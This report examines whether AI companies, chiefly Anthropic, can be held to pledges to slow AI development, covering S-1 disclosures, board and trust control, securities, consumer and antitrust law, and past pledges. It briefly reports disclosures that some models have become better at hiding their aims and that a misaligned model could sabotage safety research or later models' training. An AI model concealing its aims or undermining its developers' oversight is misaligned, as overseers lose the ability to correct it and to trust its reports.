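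The share price rose again after the November delay became public, but the cost of a six-week delay would be hard to see in a share price. If every future profit arrived six weeks late and investors discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, the company would lose about 1.1 per cent of its value. That is about $16 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, but newly listed shares can move several times as much in a day for other reasons. A large fall would have meant that investors feared something worse, such as the company losing its lead to OpenAI.

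Investors have reacted more clearly to slower sales. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 per cent when its third-quarter revenue came out, even though investors already knew the quarter had been difficult. Pauses that don't reduce revenue may therefore be easy to keep, and these are the kind Anthropic has tried so far. A pause that let a competitor take its customers could be harder to keep. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

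Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. They can legally accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the law doesn't specify when they should. The Associated Press noted that the few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller, so there is little precedent for a listed company of Anthropic's size.

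The US government reacted more sharply than any other customer, in a dispute over how Anthropic's models could be used rather than how fast the company developed them. In February President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic has therefore kept to one limit even though it lost business by doing so. This is weaker evidence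 about whether it would slow development, since that could give a rival a lasting lead, but it is better evidence than a statement would be.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as giving investors a narrower message, that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but regarded the rest of the pacing plan as useful only if the whole industry took part. The essay, too, made a unilateral commitment only on the evaluators. Readers who took it as a promise to slow down could have corrected that mistake by reading the S-1.

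The bigger contrast is over recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had given as a main reason for slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes that "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic believes that someone will close the loop anyway and wants everyone to do it more slowly. But investors who bought shares because of that plan were not hoping for a slowdown.

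Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of the filing to risks. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that the concern exists within the company. Its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models' training. Some models have become better at hiding their aims, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

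Readers disagree about how candid the S-1's risk disclosures are. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing the S-1 with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 25 per cent. A founders' letter on Anthropic's investor website begins with faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, "if managed well".

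For anyone trying to judge its promises, the most useful passage in the filings concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company meets the threshold if AI does all its researchers' work at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace at which its models improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the text:

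- 26 October: Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- 2 November: It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- 10 November: It announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last change came on the day the roadshow began, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, the company had published a report saying it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. The two statements do not conflict, since the report is about a single model and the change is about the company's overall direction. But someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications would have missed the change, which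 was the more important of the two.

Outsiders cannot easily check the determination, because it rests partly on forecasts that Anthropic has not published. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of the company's August risk report, calculated that the report's figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought the company had probably not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

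Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for more detailed records of its AI development, more security research and systematic tests of alignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Yet within three weeks the company announced a training delay and a waiting period that it would follow alone. Either it changed its mind in November or it had been willing to do more than it told investors.

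### Rival explanations and their tests

A company might call for a slowdown for several reasons besides believing that one is needed. The table gives a distinguishing prediction for each explanation and compares it with events up to early December 2026.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | The company accepts losses when it has little to gain from being seen to do so, and extends a pause when safety work is late | Partly borne out by the training delay; the decision in January will be a better test |
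| Publicity for the product's power | Warnings are most dramatic where buyers are deciding | Mostly not borne out: Anthropic was more restrained in the S-1 than in its essays |
| Rules that burden rivals | The company backs rules that cost its competitors more, and resists those that cost it more | Untested until it lobbies on an actual bill |
| Cover for a shortage of chips | Pauses start when chips are scarce and end when new ones arrive, whatever the state of safety work | Chips were scarce in the third quarter; the end of the pause is still to come |
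| Legal protection | Warnings appear first in legal filings, and the company revises them as its knowledge changes | Borne out for the S-1, but this does not explain the essays |
| Pressure from staff | Statements follow employees' demands and go about as far as those demands | The order fits, but Amodei went further than the staff statement did |

The publicity explanation has some support, because warnings, new models and share filings all came within two weeks in June. Fortune (2026) remarked at the time that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. But if fear sold shares, the roadshow was the time to use it, and Anthropic led with medicine and economic growth. Several of its admissions would also make poor advertising, such as its admission that it failed to notice its own research speeding up.

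Legal protection better explains those admissions. A company that warns investors about a danger is better protected legally if the danger later materialises, so even an insincere company has a reason to be frank. With the threshold announcement, for example, Anthropic updated its filing faster than its public safety pages. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from the warnings in an S-1 about the risks a company sees, but very little about whether it will act on them. Anthropic had no legal need to publish the essays, though lawyers may have influenced their careful wording, in which the company "hopes" to formalise its steps and "may" lengthen its wait.

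The law Amodei outlined in November would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs and would expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic would not need to ask for that much if it only wanted to hold back its rivals, an idea that draws on his remark that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But an outline is easy to publish, and a company can quietly oppose the clauses it dislikes once a bill exists.

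Staff had an obvious influence on Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which came after more than 500 Anthropic employees signed the July statement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, so Anthropic's leaders had reason to reassure the people who had joined because of that movement. But the July statement asked only for tools that would make a later slowdown possible. Pressure from staff does not explain why Amodei went further, unless employees were asking for more in private.

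Apart from sincere concern, the most serious explanation for the training delay is a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company pays such prices when it needs more chips than it has. If Anthropic didn't have enough for a large training run in November, it gave up little by delaying. But it had the money to rent more and had just shown that it was willing to pay a premium. A shortage would also not explain why it moved staff from building models to security work, unless the shortage had left them without work.

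These two explanations imply different behaviour in January. If Anthropic has the chips and still extends the delay because its security work is unfinished, a shortage cannot be the reason. If it resumes as soon as new data centres open and publishes nothing about what it achieved in the meantime, a shortage is the better explanation. Its fourth-quarter spending on short-term computing will not settle the question alone, because that spending could fall either when new chips arrive or when a postponed training run frees existing ones. Outsiders would also need the delivery dates of the long-term capacity, which the embedded evaluators could ask to see.

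## Who can hold a company to its word

If Anthropic resumes training in January before its security work is finished, its own directors will have the clearest power to stop it. The relevant law mostly punishes companies for lying about their plans and rarely stops them from changing those plans. Investors could sue only if the company had misled them and they had lost money. Regulators could act only if the promise had become part of something the law covers, such as a published safety framework.

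### Control of Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose. In its S-1, Anthropic describes that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors may therefore slow the company down at shareholders' expense, but they are not required to.

Only shareholders can sue directors for striking that balance badly, even if a dangerous model might harm other people. Under Delaware law, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Going public made such a suit against Anthropic's directors far easier to bring, because 2 per cent of the company would be worth about $30 billion at the listing valuation. Winning would still be hard, because courts defer to directors who were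 well informed and had no conflict of interest, and there is hardly any case law.

Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees that can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees hold no equity in the company, according to its announcement that the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke was joining them (Anthropic, 2026). They serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

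The seven founders control the other three seats. The S-1 confirms widespread reports that a single share, held by a company the founders own together, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

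Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out the board for slowing down or for refusing to. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, cannot either, because their shares carry no general vote. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not give them, though there is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

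#### What the trust can and cannot do

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees wanted a slowdown, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Shortly before the S-1 appeared, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, overstated the trust's direct power by describing it as able to block important decisions.

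In October, the trust also had an empty seat where it needed a director to hold a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the trust's directors had voted for a pause and the others against it, he would have decided. The company's listing brought a new charter, and the trust can fill its seat, but anyone relying on the trust as a check should first find out whether it has.

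The available details support a narrower claim than Mowshowitz's conclusion from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' special shares vote "only on certain limited matters", according to the S-1. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one such matter. When the trust fills a designated one of its four board seats, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article.

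If employees backed someone for a single seat who sided with the three directors the founders elect, those four would outvote the trust's other three. But the founders would need both the committee and the employees, and this is a way to contest one appointment, not a general veto. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no provision that let shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops suspected that any mechanism for dissolving the trust was in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

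The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public case of it using them to stop or delay a model. It is also unclear how such a decision would reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model. However, two of the directors the trust appointed make up the board's safety and risk committee, where an objection would naturally start.

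### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI's commercial business is also a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The foundation owns only 26 per cent of the business, but it can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

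The OpenAI committee's stated power to halt releases is more explicit than any power that someone outside management is known to have at Anthropic. But it doesn't cover development, so the foundation might have to replace directors to stop a training run against management's wishes. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further term, which requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, while Anthropic's directors have to balance the mission with shareholders' returns.

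The people who would use these powers are also close to the business. Many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the problem. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

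OpenAI's board has used its strongest power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode shows little about how a board would handle a dangerous model. It does show that employees can reverse a board's lawful decision by threatening to leave together.

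| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a slowdown? | The chief executive or a majority of the board | The chief executive or a majority of the board; for releases, also the Safety and Security Committee |
| Who could bring one about by changing directors? | The trust, through four of seven seats | The foundation, through every seat |
| Who could reverse one? | The chief executive, unless the board objects, or a majority of the board | The same, except that management could not override the committee's halt on a release |
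| Who has influence without a formal power? | Staff, suppliers and large customers | Staff, investors and large customers |

In both companies, the chief executive who announced support for slowing down can usually end the slowdown. The board can stop him only if enough directors are willing to oppose him and the staff do not take his side.

### What investors can do

People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering have a strong claim under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the S-1 misstated an important fact or left out a fact that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

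Plans and forecasts in an S-1 also have less legal protection than usual. Since 1995 a "safe harbour" has shielded listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they gave meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where buyers have little history against which to check a company's forecasts. Courts can still dismiss a claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast, but a careless promise is riskier in an S-1 than in an essay published after the sale. Amodei's November essay came ten days after the offering closed, so Anthropic could probably claim the safe harbour for the plans in it.

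Vague promises seldom support a legal claim. Courts treat phrases such as "we put safety first" as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on. Statements of belief are almost as hard to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker hides important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had told investors that it "hoped" to lengthen its waiting period, investors who sued would have to show that it had no such hope or had concealed facts that undermined it.

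A risk warning is not a promise, so a company cannot break it, but the warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had left its warnings about privacy risks unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The case gives lawyers a reason to keep risk warnings up to date. It may also explain why Anthropic changed its S-1 within a week, from saying that it might overlook an acceleration in its research to saying that it had already overlooked one.

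Securities law protects investors, who may profit when a company breaks a promise to slow down. Under section 11, investors can recover damages only if shares fall below the offer price, so Anthropic's buyers can recover nothing while its shares trade above the $83 offer price. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't need to show that investors lost money. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. But those claims concerned what the firms were already doing. A company that sincerely planned a six-month pause and abandoned it after one month would not have misstated its plans.

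### Deceptive claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and some states also let consumers sue. These laws cover claims like "An outside evaluator tested this model before release," because a customer might choose the product for that reason. They are much harder to apply to a statement like "We will start training our next model in January," because it doesn't describe the product on sale.

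A first FTC case usually ends in an order, and large fines follow only if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over promises about users' privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC has also pursued exaggerated claims about AI, including those of DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer and paid $193,000. These cases concerned how companies handled data or described their products, not how fast they developed them.

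Consumer law could still apply to a promise of restraint if the company used that promise to sell something. If Anthropic advertised Claude to hospitals by saying that it always waits 14 days before using a new model in research, a hospital might reasonably rely on that. An essay addressed to lawmakers and the public is less directly tied to a sale, so the FTC would have to argue that it still influenced customers.

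### Laws that turn a safety framework into a duty

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to write down how they manage severe risks. The laws identify these developers partly by how many calculations they use to train a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Similar large developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
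| When does it apply? | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who can enforce it? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

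SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves the company to decide how cautious that framework is. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. Anthropic's 14-day wait appears only in an essay, so breaking it would not violate the company's framework. If Anthropic added the wait to its framework, the state could fine it for using a new model for capability research on the tenth day.

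A company can still lawfully drop a promise by changing its framework. If the change is significant, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

An early accusation under the law led to a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Only the attorney general could take OpenAI to court. A company that copies an ambiguous promise from an essay into a legally binding document leaves room for the same kind of dispute.

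The state fines are also tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A fine that small cannot by itself deter a breach worth $100 million, so deterrence also depends on the embarrassment of a public case and the chance of several violations at once. New York's law closely follows California's and takes effect in January, so it has not yet been enforced.

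The European fine could be far larger, since three per cent of Anthropic's current annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and, in serious cases, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the European market. To show that they comply, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter covers safety frameworks, risk assessment and incident reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show this some other way.

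The Commission has held its enforcement powers over these models only since August, so it is too early to judge how willingly it will use them. The powers also give it more control over what companies sell in Europe than over what they do elsewhere. It could take a model off the European market, but it would have a much weaker legal basis for stopping an American company from using an unreleased model in California.

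None of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI. They can make a company follow the precautions it has chosen, and in Europe they can keep an unsafe model off the market, but they don't require restraint from a company whose framework promises none. The statutory waiting period in Amodei's November outline would change that. A regulation based on the White House Accord, which currently has no legal force, might also change it, but only if the regulation added a limit, since the Accord has none.

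### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down might break it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to delay better products resembles the agreements to limit output that courts treat most harshly. Companies that violate the Act can be fined up to $100 million and sued for three times the damage their customers suffered, and individuals can go to prison.

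Governments have taken action before against companies accused of agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the large American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those companies held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that they think might endanger it. That difference is morally important, but it may not be enough to make an agreement legal in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court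 left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful in a particular industry.

Even a public conditional promise carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop a price war. An AI company that says "we will slow down if OpenAI does" has a better motive, but it also tells a competitor what terms it would accept. A promise tied to an outside event, such as an evaluator finding a dangerous capability, is safer than one tied to a rival's conduct.

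Competition law allows companies to share safety research, work on common tests and lobby together for legislation. A standard that each company remains free to reject is easier to defend than an agreement that nobody will train a larger model before June. The legal risk is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but a weak reason to refuse to share test results or admit evaluators.

Governments can remove most of the obstacle that antitrust law creates. The simplest way is to pass a law that requires every company to wait, so that the companies don't need an agreement. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act and have an official supervise them so that they don't become agreements on prices. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and officials used it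 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover an agreement to slow down, since its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. A smaller step is for companies to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over a proposal, though a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a state from suing.

### Promises ranked by how hard they are to revoke

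The list runs from the easiest promise to abandon to the hardest.

| Form of the promise | What the company has to do to get out of it | Who can object formally |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blog post or interview | Announce a change, or say nothing | Usually nobody |
| 2. Plan described in an S-1 | Change the plan, if the description was honest when investors relied on it | Shareholders and the securities regulator, if it was not |
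| 3. Safety framework covered by SB 53 | Amend the framework and publish the reasons | California's attorney general, if the company ignores the framework or hides the change |
| 4. Contract with an outside party | Let it expire, renegotiate it or pay damages | The other party |
| 5. Company charter | Win the votes of the board and shareholders, and of any group with a special veto | Directors and shareholders |
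| 6. Settlement with an attorney general or regulator | Persuade the official or a court to change it | The official |
| 7. Statutory duty | Persuade the legislature to change the law, or a court to strike it down | The regulator named in the law |

The order is approximate. A contract that either side can cancel with a week's notice is weaker than a framework. A charter binds Anthropic's founders less than it would bind most managers, because they already hold a majority of the general vote. A charter promise would restrain them more if changing it also required the trust's consent.

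A promise that is hard to revoke can also be too weak to slow anything down. SB 53 is a statute, but a company can obey it fully while developing AI as fast as it likes. The 14-day wait and the training delay would slow Anthropic somewhat, but both are in the first row. Anthropic could move the wait to the third row by adding it to its framework. If it intends to keep the wait, it would give up little except the freedom to make exceptions quietly, so a refusal would be some evidence that it wants that freedom.

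### The case for keeping promises flexible

Companies also have a respectable reason to avoid binding promises. Knowledge about AI changes quickly, so a rule that makes sense one year can be useless or harmful the next. A company that bound itself to a limit on pretraining might find that most of the danger now came from later stages of training. A fixed 60-day wait might stop it from using a new model to fix a security flaw the model had found. Laws have the same weakness. California and the EU both use the amount of training computation to decide which models to cover, but better methods could make a dangerous model possible below either threshold.

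The value of letting a company drop a promise to wait depends on how it would use that freedom. Suppose a waiting period has an 80 per cent chance of remaining useful, with a benefit of 10, and a 20 per cent chance of becoming harmful, with a harm of 10. If the company can't drop the promise, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If it can drop the promise, and always does so when the wait becomes harmful, the harm disappears. But it may also drop a useful wait because it has become expensive. If the probability of its dropping a useful wait for that reason is *a*, the expected benefit is 8(1 − *a*). With these numbers, an outsider should prefer the flexible promise only if *a* is below one quarter, which makes the expected benefit greater than 6.

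A middle option is to let someone other than the company control the exceptions. Amodei's outline for lawmakers does this by letting a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period. A law could also expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it. Without a new law, Anthropic could promise in a contract not to shorten its 14-day wait unless an outside evaluator first agrees in writing that the reason is technical and not commercial.

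## How AI companies have kept their earlier pledges

Whether a company should be free to drop its own promises depends on how often it would drop them for bad reasons. The most direct evidence is whether AI companies kept their earlier pledges. They have made public safety promises since at least 2018, and some are now old enough to check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), guarding model weights against theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but none was to slow down.

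*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the text of the eight commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company protects children. A company earned a point on an indicator only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

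The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic was one indicator behind, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The table shows the average for each commitment and the scores of four frontier AI companies, in per cent.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
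| Public reporting on models | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 |
| Research on societal risks | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Red-teaming | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Protecting model weights | 17 or 23 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

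The two averages for model weights come from an inconsistency in the study. In their summary, Wang and colleagues give 17 per cent and count Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the eleven companies with no points. In their detailed scores, they give Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting weights by either average.

#### What the scores leave open

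A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, so the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and the companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. Anthropic's zero for helping with society's greatest challenges may reflect what it published more than what it did.

Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that don't make audio or image models received full marks for labelling, and the eight that do averaged 84 per cent. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned its child-protection point for working with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual abuse material.

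The scores also don't show that the pledge changed any company's conduct. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that sells a model would do that anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Even the later group had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. To find out whether the pledge changed conduct, researchers would have to compare each company's practices before and after signing, and ideally compare any changes with those at similar companies that never signed.

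The scoring also required a lot of judgement. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and at first agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to vague wording in the commitments.

A company can also satisfy a yes-or-no indicator with poor work. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but the Washington Post reported that it rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review written a year after the first signatures. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

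The two assessments also differ over rewards for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues later gave it full marks. OpenAI may have changed the programme in the meantime, or Wang and colleagues may have accepted weaker evidence than Stein-Perlman would have. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly, because the loose wording allowed it.

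### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made the most ambitious pledge by a frontier AI company, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each pairing a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own.

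The promise worked like this:

1. Anthropic would test a model for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months.
2. It would set the tests to give a warning early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.
3. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk.
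4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would resume only once those measures were in place.

This was much more specific than most of the 2026 statements. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

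Anthropic also publicised the promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. It said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

#### How the promise changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions. These are the changes that most affected the promise:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
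| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It tests every six months instead of every three. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The level 3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders. |
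| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the unilateral promise to pause. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. |

The October 2024 exception was a large change. The first version allowed looser safeguards only in an emergency, but the new one allowed them if a competitor was careless. The summaries in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would not have known how much the exception had grown.

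Some of the changes loosened rules that Anthropic had found hard to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted four lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It argued that the longer testing interval would prevent rushed work. The insider change came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under level 3. Anthropic said the dangers it had in mind at that level did not depend on a few employees being able to steal the model. Both explanations are reasonable, but an outsider could not easily tell whether they were the real reasons for the changes or excuses.

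While the promise lasted, the threat of a pause led Anthropic to build safeguards in time to avoid one. When the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, it released the model with stronger security and automated filters for dangerous requests and answers. Its researchers had reported a few months earlier that a test version of these filters raised the cost of running a model by about 24 per cent.

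#### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This is the futility argument described earlier, that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive gave the same reason to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

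Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay development, both conditional on competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

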